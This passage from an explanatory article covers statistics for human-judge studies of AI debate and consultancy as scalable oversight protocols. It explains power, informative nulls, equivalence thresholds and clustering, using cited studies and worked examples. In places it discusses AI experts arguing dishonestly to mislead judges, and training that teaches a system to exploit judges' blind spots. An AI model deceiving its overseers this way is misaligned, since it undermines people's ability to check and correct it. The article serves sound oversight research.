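# When a null result from human judges is informative: statistical power and equivalence in studies of AI debate and consultancy

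## What human-judge studies measure, and why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Companies train AI systems using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score a model's answers and training pushes the model toward what they approved. This works only as far as those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Where they can't, training rewards answers that merely sound right. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors *scalable oversight*, and they have proposed several procedures, or protocols, to help the supervisors. The best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

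Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments could settle whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They suggested that human experts play the part of the AI systems, because language models of the time could not hold a serious debate. Later studies have used both human and AI debaters. Most of them compare the share of correct judgments under two conditions, and the difference between those shares, in percentage points, is the *accuracy gain*. Many of the studies are small, and several found no statistically significant difference, which is called a *null result*. How informative a null result is depends on what the study compared and how precisely it measured the difference.

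### A typical experiment

Oversight protocols are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but an experiment needs questions with known answers. Irving and Askell therefore suggest using questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge cannot. They also require that the wrong answer be plausible, that the debaters know more than the judge, and that a complete proof not fit inside the debate. Finally, there must be enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, which is difficult for small studies.

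*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind, run at New York University. In one version, the debaters and judges were all human.

1. The researchers take a question about a long science fiction story from QuALITY, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions. They keep only hard ones, which most readers with 45 seconds of access to the story got wrong and all readers with unlimited time got right. They pair the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one.
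2. Two debaters read the whole story. One must defend the correct answer and the other the wrong one. The judge sees only the question and the two answers, and records a starting probability for each.
3. The debaters write opening statements at the same time and afterwards take turns. A turn holds up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation from the story. The software highlights verbatim quotations, so the judge knows that those words, at least, are real.
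4. After each round the judge revises the probabilities and either asks for another round, at a small cost, or stops.
5. The last probabilities are the verdict, which the researchers score against the answer key.

The judge's score is $\log_2(p) - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the penalty for continuing, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe. For the main comparison, though, the researchers use accuracy, which is how often the judge favoured the correct answer.

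The questions are about obscure fiction, so judges can't answer them from general knowledge, and their starting probabilities lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Guessing therefore gives about 50% accuracy, and nearly everything above that comes from the session itself. The ceiling is below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' own ratings of the questions to estimate it at roughly 92.5%. A protocol can therefore improve accuracy by at most about 42 points over guessing, and by only 12 or 13 points over a baseline of 80%.

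Other studies change parts of this design. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from human judges but had AI models argue for a fixed three rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before people without expertise in them, and hid no text. This is closer to the situation oversight researchers worry about, but judges may already have opinions on the topics.

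### Debate, consultancy and the other baselines

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline. Researchers have compared it with several, and "debate made no difference" is a different finding for each.

The commonest is *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for a single assigned answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it as a baseline, gave the consultant the correct answer half of the time, at random. They also doubled the consultant's length limits, so that a judge could receive as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one unreliable expert facing a person who cannot check the claims. If judges accept an honest consultant's answer with probability $a$ and a dishonest consultant's answer with probability $b$, their accuracy is

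$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b).$$

A judge who believes every consultant has $a = b = 1$ and scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A judge who believes 90% of honest consultants and half of the dishonest ones scores 70%.

Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds, but not whether either protocol works well, since both could raise judges' accuracy far above chance and still tie. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people get AI advice in practice.

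To find out whether a protocol helps at all, researchers need an *unaided judge* for comparison, who sees only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this judge "naive". Carro and colleagues have each judge answer before and after the debate, and use the first answer as the unaided one. A judge who has the full text shows roughly how well anyone could do. Kenton and colleagues would count it as strong evidence for debate if judges who saw a debate clearly did better than the unaided judge and as well as the judge with the full text.

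Debates give judges evidence as well as arguments, and any benefit might come entirely from the evidence. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, separated the two. All their judges had 90 seconds with the passage. Some had only that, some also had short extracts that a writer had picked to support each answer, and some had both the extracts and the written arguments. The difference between the last two groups measures what the arguments add to the extracts. A null result there is compatible with a large benefit from the extracts, and so with a large benefit from the extracts and arguments together.

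*Deference*, which means accepting whatever the AI answers, is an easily overlooked baseline because it scores only 50% in ordinary consultancy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was correct on exactly three of the four that each person saw. Deference therefore scored 75%. A judge who scores 70% in this setting beats chance but is less accurate than someone who accepts every answer, so the human check has made the results worse.

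### What a significance test can and cannot show

Suppose that ten people each judge one debate, ten others each judge one consultancy, and eight in each group choose correctly. The accuracy gain in this sample is zero, but that doesn't show that having an opponent makes no difference.

By luck alone, another ten judges with the same protocol and the same underlying ability might easily have produced six correct answers, or nine. A significance test accounts for this by starting from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the true accuracy is the same in both conditions. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the test, were correct. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In the example the p-value is 1, the highest possible, because the observed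 difference is zero and every possible difference is at least that large.

A test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or type I error, is a significant result when no true difference exists, and the 0.05 threshold limits the rate of these to about one in twenty. A false negative, or type II error, is a failure to detect a true difference. No convention automatically limits the false negative rate, which depends on the size of the true difference and the amount of data, so researchers who want it low have to plan for that. *Power* is the probability of finding a significant difference, and so avoiding a false negative, when a true effect of a stated size exists.

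A study with ten judges per group has very little power. If debate raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a large improvement by the standards of this field, the usual test for comparing two proportions would detect it about 13% of the time, and Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small counts, about 6% of the time. Such an *underpowered* study will probably produce a null result whether or not debate works. Power also has to be calculated separately for each comparison. Recchia and colleagues planned for 85% power to detect a small effect when comparing assisted people with the model alone, but that figure does not apply to the comparison between their two groups of participants.

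A p-value alone does not show which effect sizes are compatible with the data, but a *confidence interval* does. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe the 95% interval as, in effect, the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject. One tests a true gain of zero, then of 5 points, then of 10, and so on, and keeps every value whose p-value is above 0.05. The "95%" is how often intervals built this way contain the true effect over many valid uses, not the probability that one particular interval contains it.

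For the invented study, a simple approximation needs only the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the difference would vary from one sample to another:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10}} \approx 0.18$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.35, so the interval runs from −35 to +35 percentage points. The data show no difference, but they are also compatible with an opponent who raises or lowers accuracy by 30 points. With 80 correct out of 100 in each group, the interval shrinks to about ±11 points, and with 800 out of 1,000 to about ±3.5. All three cases have an observed difference of zero and a p-value of 1, but only the largest study comes close to showing that the opponent hardly matters. Greenland and colleagues point out that even a p-value of 1 leaves many other hypotheses highly consistent with the data, so it cannot establish that there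 is no association.

### Absence of evidence

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note in the *BMJ*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference. The word implies that the trial showed the treatments to be equal, when usually it only failed to show that they differ.

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that sample, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, no higher than the chance that a conventional test gives a false positive when two treatments are identical. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to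 20 percentage points.

The consequences were worse in the note's other main example, 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant effect, but pooling all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase.

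Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misunderstandings of statistical results in every group, including people with substantial statistical education. Presenting confidence intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high.

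A null result in oversight research can redirect a whole line of work, and Irving and Askell wanted it to. They wrote that a protocol's failure with human judges gives the field time to switch to another protocol or to press for policies that slow dangerous development. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but it holds only if the failure is real. If an underpowered study leads researchers to abandon a protocol that would have worked, they will probably never find out, because few people return to an idea they believe has been refuted.

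The temptation to treat "not significant" as "no effect" appears in published papers. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found similar accuracy with and without arguments and concluded that debate is not a helpful format for such questions. The title of their single-turn paper is equally unqualified, but in the discussion they caution that the study is not strong evidence against debate in general.

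The same misreading can also work in a protocol's favour. Carro and colleagues found no significant difference between two debate conditions, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3 points, and took this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval is also consistent with a substantial loss. Irving and Askell worried most about mistakes in this direction, where an experiment makes an unsound scheme look sound.

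A null result justifies dropping a protocol only when it is an *informative null*, one whose confidence interval excludes every gain large enough to matter. The null from the invented study with ten judges per group is not informative under any sensible definition of "large enough". Whether the null from the study with a hundred per group is informative depends on whether a gain of 10 points would change anyone's decision, and researchers have to decide that before they see the data.

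## Deciding how large an accuracy gain would matter

No study can show that debate has exactly zero effect on judges, because every confidence interval has some width. A supporter of debate can therefore answer any null result by supposing that the true gain is slightly smaller than the study could detect. But data can rule out effects large enough to be worthwhile, as Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests*. "No effect" becomes a testable claim only when someone has specified the *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest accuracy gain that would change a decision.

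Researchers who set the threshold only after seeing the data can choose one that gives the conclusion they want. If a study's interval runs from −4 to +9 points, the null is informative with a threshold of 10 points but not with a threshold of 8. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review of 122 psychological studies that tested for equivalence, only 23 of which justified their threshold. They suspect that some researchers thought of the test only after getting a non-significant result. Someone reading a finished study can't set a threshold in advance, but can base one on considerations unrelated to the result, or check whether the conclusion holds across several thresholds.

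### Grounds for choosing a number

One approach starts from the room for improvement. Suppose unaided judges get 60% of questions right and judges with the full text get 92%. The *share of the gap closed* is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the protocol} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

The gap here is 32 points. A lab that wants a protocol to close at least a quarter of it would set the smallest effect of interest at 8 points, which means an accuracy of 68%.

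Setting the target at a quarter of the gap between baseline and ceiling accuracy adjusts it to the questions, so the target is never a 20-point gain where only 12 points are available. But "a quarter" is still a judgement call, and the share of the gap that a given gain closes depends heavily on where the gap starts. Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with human consultants, against their ceiling of about 92.5%. Those 10 points are 54% of the gap if it starts from consultancy, but 24% if it starts from guessing (50%). Errors in the ceiling also matter more as the baseline approaches it. If the true ceiling is 96% rather than 92%, a quarter of the gap grows from 8 points to 9 for a baseline of 60%, but from 2 points to 3 for a baseline of 84%.

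A second way to decide how large a gain would matter is to compare debate with a simpler aid. Debate requires two experts and a judge with time to read both. A lab could instead put each question to three unaided judges and take the majority answer. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. A debate protocol that takes as much judge time and gains only 3 points would then be a worse use of that time. This comparison doesn't require a lab to decide what accuracy is worth, but it does require a good estimate of the simpler aid's gain on the same questions. The 5-point gain from majority voting is probably optimistic, because several judges tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answer.

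The smallest gain that matters can also be calculated from the judge time a protocol requires. If a protocol takes $m$ extra minutes of judge time per question and raises the share of correct answers by $g$, each extra correct answer takes $m/g$ minutes. With 20 extra minutes and a gain of 8 points, that is 250 minutes. A lab willing to spend at most three hours on an extra correct answer would need a gain of $20/180$, or about 11 points. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter in Lakens's online textbook, applies the same reasoning to an invented treatment for eye irritation. If the treatment costs $20 a year and people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of irritation, it has to prevent at least half a day a year.

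Michael and colleagues' scoring rule subtracts 0.05 for each round a judge continues, which sets how much accuracy another round must add to be worthwhile. For a judge whose stated probabilities match their real accuracy, another round makes up for the penalty if it raises accuracy from 60% to 66.4%, or from 84% to 86%. Most of their protocols did badly under this rule. Judges of human consultancy were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, while someone who stayed at 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. The penalty for four rounds is at most 0.2, so it can't explain the whole shortfall. Some judges must have been confidently wrong, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

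Cost-benefit reasoning is probably the best basis for deciding how large an accuracy gain would matter when someone can put a value on a correct answer. That is feasible for routine data labelling, but much harder when a wrong answer might mean approving a dangerous system.

For debate as a training method, the ideal threshold would be the accuracy gain at which training starts to produce more truthful systems. Lakens's chapter gives an example of a threshold that comes from theory. Burriss and colleagues tested the idea that women's faces redden during the fertile phase as a signal to men. They found reddening, but too little for the naked eye to see, so the hypothesis failed even though the effect was real. Oversight researchers have no equivalent measurement of the smallest accuracy gain that would affect training, and a single figure for average accuracy may not be enough. Judges' random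 mistakes partly cancel out over many training examples, but if judges reliably fall for one kind of false answer, training will teach the system to produce it. A 2-point gain that removes such a weakness could improve training more than an 8-point gain from judges being less careless.

The weakest basis for deciding how large a gain would matter is the size of gain that earlier studies could detect. A study with 100 independent judgments per condition and a baseline accuracy of 60% has 80% power only for gains of about 18 points or more, which is over half of the 32-point gap in the example above. Even an observed gain of 13 points, from 60 correct to 73, would narrowly miss significance. The smallest difference that can reach significance in a given design is its *critical effect size*. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends calculating it when planning a study,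 to see whether effects of that size are plausible.

Lakens proposed in 2017 that researchers with no better basis for a threshold use the smallest effect their resources let them detect reliably. He acknowledged that this can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. For replications, Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach sets the threshold at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 10 points for the study above. If a larger replication excludes a gain of 10 points, it casts doubt on the original finding, because the original study could hardly have detected anything smaller. But a gain of 9 points might still be worthwhile. Using this method to decide whether a protocol is worth having would reward poor studies, because a smaller original study gives a larger threshold, which is easier to exclude.

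### Eight points in odds and in Cohen's d

Researchers don't always report gains in percentage points. Some use *odds*, the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and compare two conditions by the ratio of their odds. Others use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A single judgment is either right or wrong, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the accuracy. This is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%. The same 8 points therefore look larger on both scales as accuracy rises:

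| Accuracy before and after | Odds before and after | Odds ratio | Cohen's d, one judgment each | Share of the gap to 92% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 58% | 1.00 to 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.16 | 19% |
| 60% to 68% | 1.50 to 2.13 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 25% |
| 76% to 84% | 3.17 to 5.25 | 1.66 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 84% to 92% | 5.25 to 11.50 | 2.19 | 0.25 | 100% |

An odds ratio threshold of 1.42 corresponds to a gain of 8 points from a baseline of 60% but only about 4 points from 84%. Some meta-analyses instead calculate d from the odds ratio, multiplying its natural logarithm by $\sqrt{3}/\pi$. This gives 0.19 for the rise from 60% to 68% and 0.43 for the rise from 84% to 92%, so readers need to know which formula produced a given d.

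Another drawback of Cohen's d in judge studies is that it can depend on how many questions each judge answers. If the researchers analyse each judge's percentage correct, the standard deviation is that of the percentages, which vary less than single answers do. With four independent questions per judge, the rise from 60% to 68% becomes d = 0.33 instead of 0.17, although the protocol is no better. Recchia and colleagues planned to detect a small effect of d = 0.2. If each participant's four answers were independent and had a 75% chance of being right, that effect would be a difference of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for single judgments.

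Lakens's chapter recommends setting thresholds in raw units, which are percentage points for judge accuracy. One reason is that a threshold in d has to be converted to raw units using the standard deviation of the data being tested, which biases the test slightly. In his 2017 paper, Lakens considered standardized units more intuitive for psychologists, who often measure the same thing on different scales. That argument has little force here because every study measures judge accuracy as a percentage.

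Percentage points are also the natural unit when every mistake is equally bad, because eight more correct answers per hundred then matter equally at any baseline. Odds are more useful to someone who needs errors to be rare, since going from 84% to 92% halves the error rate, while going from 60% to 68% cuts it by a fifth. Near the ceiling, a null result can be uninformative in either unit. If baseline judges already reach 84% and the ceiling is 92%, no protocol can gain 10 points, so an interval that excludes a 10-point gain adds nothing to what the ceiling already implies.

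### Whose decision it is

Drug regulators often fix the margin within which two treatments count as equivalent. Lakens doubts that such general rules will or should emerge in psychology. In oversight research, too, people making different decisions will need different margins.

A lab choosing between two protocols that cost the same can reasonably pick the one with the higher estimated accuracy, even if the difference is only 2 points. If one takes twice as long, the lab needs the cost calculation above. The lab should also consider losses in accuracy, since a cheaper protocol may be the right choice if it is at most slightly less accurate.

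A funder is deciding whether a line of research deserves more money, so the gain with today's experts is only part of the evidence. A 3-point gain that grows as the experts get better could be worth more than a 10-point gain that shrinks. Michael and colleagues argue that debate's gain grows, because judges did better with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4, whereas in consultancy they did worse with skilled humans. A funder might therefore learn little from a null result in a study with weak debaters, however narrow its interval.

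Someone arguing that an AI system is safe mostly needs an upper limit on how often the judge is wrong, particularly when the expert is trying to mislead. Raising accuracy from 60% to 68% still leaves 32 wrong answers in every hundred, so an 8-point gain that a lab would welcome might be irrelevant to the safety argument.

### The dispute over baselines

An eight-point gain in accuracy over an unaided judge means something different from the same gain over consultancy, and critics say the usual form of consultancy is too easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, agree with Kenton and colleagues, who object that a consultant with an assigned side argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also don't consider an unaided judge a fair baseline for accuracy, because that judge has less information.

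They object to judge accuracy itself as well. In an imaginary protocol that they call OpenTrust, the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are usually truthful, so OpenTrust would score very well, although it involves no oversight at all. Their alternative is the *agent score difference*, which measures how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth:

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

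Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true answer, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability when it argues for the false one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

The agent score difference is closer to what matters for training, but accuracy under assigned sides is not as far from it as the criticism suggests. The earlier formula for accuracy in consultancy can be rewritten as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$, where $a-b$ is the honest consultant's advantage in being believed. If the honest side wins a debate with probability $p$, its advantage is $p-(1-p)$, and accuracy is again one half plus half of that advantage. So if an expert's reward depends only on whether the judge believes it, comparing accuracies also compares the incentives to tell the truth. The two measures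 can disagree when the reward depends on the logarithm of the judge's probability. For example, a sceptical judge who assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 to the answers of honest and dishonest consultants puts an average probability of 0.6 on the right answer, and so does a judge who assigns 0.8 and 0.6. But the agent score difference is 0.69 with the sceptical judge and 0.29 with the other.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, and debate did best. Results from a single AI judge are little evidence about human judges, but they support the view that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat.

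In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) thinks researchers should check whether their debate protocol improves on a stronger baseline, open consultancy with an expert trained to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are generally easier to defend, even an expert with bad intentions gets the most reward by telling the truth, and the side it chooses becomes the final answer. Open consultancy might even beat debate when judges are erratic, because a noisy judge can decide any single debate wrongly, while an expert that can't predict the noise does best by choosing the side that is more convincing on average.

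One of the researchers behind the debate experiments replied in the comments that assigned-side consultancy is meant to show how much useful information a judge gets from the protocol, not to be a practical way to get answers. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, and differences between protocols become hard to see. Starting both protocols at 50% removes that advantage. The commenter added that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the AI also chooses its answer. Roger accepted assigned-side consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but maintained that anyone asking how best to use an untrustworthy expert should compare debate with the best alternative.

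A second commenter challenged the assumption that truth is easier to defend. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. If judges who hear only one side find false answers more convincing, open consultancy will systematically lead them to wrong answers.

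Both sides have a point because the baselines inform different decisions. Assigned-side consultancy isolates resistance to dishonest experts, so it suits a researcher testing whether an opponent helps expose lies. A lab deciding what to deploy also needs to know whether debate beats open consultancy, which has been a harder test even without the training Roger has in mind. Recchia and colleagues note that both their own work and that of Kenton and colleagues found it difficult to beat reliably. A gain of 3 points over a good open consultant could matter more than 8 points over an assigned one, so researchers should set a separate smallest effect of interest for each comparison.

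### Accuracy when the expert is wrong

Letting the expert choose its answer creates a problem for anyone interpreting a null result. Suppose the expert is right on 90% of questions and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The judge's accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%.$$

Now suppose a new protocol leads the judge to reject 40% of the wrong answers instead of 10%. That is a large improvement in oversight, but average accuracy rises by only 3 points. If the judge also accepts 86.7% of the right answers instead of 90%, average accuracy stays at 82%. A very large study could then find a narrow interval around zero for the change in average accuracy and correctly report an informative null, even though the judge catches four times as many errors.

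Kenton and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off with AI judges. The judges did a little worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the AI they were judging chose the correct answer, but much better when it chose the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues also found that showing people arguments for both answers helped on questions where the model was wrong, though it gave no overall advantage.

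Assigning the sides at random makes half of the cases dishonest, but average accuracy can still mislead if judges do better on one kind of case than the other. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 80% of consultancies with an AI consultant, but this averages 87% when the consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. With human consultants, judges did worse when the consultant was dishonest, and were deceived 40% of the time.

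A study meant to inform a safety argument therefore needs a separate threshold for the smallest effect that would matter when the expert is wrong, and enough of those cases to measure the effect. If the expert chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, it will be wrong in only about 20 of 200 judgments.

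## Computing an honest confidence interval for a gain in judge accuracy

Whether a null result is informative depends on how wide its confidence interval is, and the common mistakes in computing the interval make it too narrow. These mistakes can make a chance difference look significant or an uninformative null result look informative.

Take an invented study with two groups of ten judges. Each judge decides 20 cases, one group after consultancies and the other after debates, so each condition has 200 judgments. The consultancy judges get 150 right (75%) and the debate judges get 156 right (78%). The usual standard error of the difference between two proportions is

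$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} \approx 0.042.$$

A single judgment has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent judgments has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, and the standard error is the square root of that sum. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96, as before, gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the 95% interval is 3 ± 8.3 points, or −5.3 to +11.3.

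A lab that cares only about gains of 12 points or more would call this null result informative. But the formula treats the 400 judgments as if 400 people had each judged a different question, when only 20 people took part.

### Why judgments are not independent

Some judges read more carefully than others or are harder to fool. A judge who got the first ten questions right is therefore more likely than average to get the eleventh right, so the eleventh answer adds less information than an answer from a new judge would.

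Judgments can be related in other ways too. Some questions have such a tempting wrong answer that most judges choose it under any protocol. QuALITY has several questions about each story, so a judge who has followed one debate about a story starts the next one knowing part of the plot. If five judges read the same debate transcript, their five judgments come from only one debate, and one well-chosen quotation may persuade all five. A skilled debater who appears in dozens of debates influences the judgments in all of them.

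Statisticians call this dependence *clustering*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured its effect in tests of Anthropic's language models. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for questions that share a passage. On RACE-H, which also asks several questions per passage, it was only 10% larger, so the format of a test is a poor guide to the size of the correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors in typical evaluations of language models to be 40 to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. These evaluations involve no human judges, who are a further source of clustering.

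### The design effect

Suppose that one judgment has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two judgments by the same judge have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the judge's average over $m$ judgments contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

Independent judgments would give $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and $\rho$ is the *intracluster correlation coefficient*, or ICC. Kerry and Bland (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, define the ICC as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

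$$\text{ICC} = \frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2 + s_w^2},$$

where $s_c^2$ is the variance of the true cluster averages and $s_w^2$ is the variance within a cluster. Here each judge is a cluster.

At an average accuracy of 75%, an ICC of 0.026 means that judges' long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points, so about two thirds of judges fall between 68% and 82%. That is an ordinary amount of variation between people, but with 20 judgments per judge it gives a design effect of $1 + 19 \times 0.026 = 1.49$, which raises the variance by half. The interval widens to between −7.2 and +13.2 points and no longer excludes the 12-point gain.

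| ICC | Standard deviation of judges' true accuracy | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments per group | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1.00 | 200 | −5.3 to +11.3 |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 1.19 | 168 | −6.1 to +12.1 |
| 0.026 | 7 points | 1.49 | 134 | −7.2 to +13.2 |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 1.95 | 103 | −8.6 to +14.6 |
| 0.10 | 14 points | 2.90 | 69 | −11.1 to +17.1 |

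Most published ICCs come from medicine. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (Adams et al., 2004) estimated ICCs for 1,039 variables from 31 studies and found a median of 0.010, with a quarter above 0.032. These figures are probably too low for judge studies, where the outcome is the judge's own decision. Kerry and Bland expect higher ICCs when a trial tries to change what doctors do, because the doctors' own responses then vary as well. They compare a trial that measured patients' cholesterol, with an ICC of 0.0036, to a trial of guidelines for doctors who refer patients for X-rays, with an ICC of 0.019.

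The number of judgments per judge matters as much as the ICC. Recchia and colleagues' participants each judged four questions, so an ICC of 0.026 would raise the variance by only 8%.

ICCs for right-or-wrong outcomes can be reported on two scales. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* reports them on the observed scale, which the design effect formula requires. Software for logistic models often reports them on the log-odds scale instead. On that scale, the same 7-point spread between judges gives an ICC of about 0.04, and using that number in the formula would overstate the correction.

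### Pairing by question or by judge

Researchers can narrow the interval by comparing the two protocols on the same questions. Suppose that 200 questions each go to one consultancy judge and one debate judge, with these results:

| | Debate judge right | Debate judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy judge right** | 135 | 15 |
| **Consultancy judge wrong** | 21 | 29 |

The accuracies are still 75% and 78%. Only the 36 questions on which the two judges' results differ say anything about the difference between the protocols. There are $b = 21$ gains, where only the debate judge was right, and $c = 15$ losses, where only the consultancy judge was right. Among $n = 200$ pairs, the accuracy gain is $(b-c)/n$, or 3 points, and its standard error is

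$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.030.$$

Before accounting for judge clustering, the interval runs from −2.9 to +8.9 points, compared with −5.3 to +11.3 without pairing. Pairing narrows the interval because some questions were easy for both judges or hard for both. If the two judges' results were unrelated, the expected counts would be 39 gains and 33 losses, and the formula would give the unpaired standard error of 0.042.

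In Miller's notation, pairing reduces the variance by $2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the expected scores on a question under the two conditions. In the table above, the correlation between the two judges' results is 0.5, which halves the variance. (Miller gives a reduction of a third for his own example with a correlation of 0.5, but this is an arithmetical slip, since his formula gives a half there too.) A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic when only one person judges each question under each protocol, because differences in luck and ability between the two people make their results on the same question less alike. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be −4.4 to +10.4.

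The matching significance test is McNemar's, which divides $b-c$ by $\sqrt{b+c}$. Here the result is 1, far short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The test has several versions, and the choice of version alone can produce a null result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios. Even with 100 pairs, the "exact conditional" version had a false positive rate barely above 3%, when 5% was allowed, which reduced its power. In a cancer study with 16 gains and 6 losses, it gives p = 0.053, while the ordinary version gives 0.033. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a small modification of the exact conditional version, called the mid-p test, which gives 0.035 and never exceeded the 5% limit in their scenarios.

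Pairing by question doesn't remove differences between judges, because different people still judge the two protocols. To remove differences in overall ability, researchers can have every judge work under both. If each of the 20 judges decides ten consultancies and ten debates, on different questions, the researchers can subtract each judge's accuracy in consultancy from the same judge's accuracy in debate, and overall ability cancels out. If debate helped every judge equally, an ICC of 0.026 would no longer widen the interval, which would return to roughly −5 to +11. If debate helps some judges more than others, that variation still widens it. Judges may also improve with practice or get tired, so researchers have to randomize the order of the protocols.

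In the closest pairing, the same judge answers the same question before and after a debate, as in Carro and colleagues' study. Most judges keep their first answer, so gains and losses are few and the interval is narrow. But the gain then includes any improvement the judge would have made just by thinking for longer.

### Judges and questions as two samples

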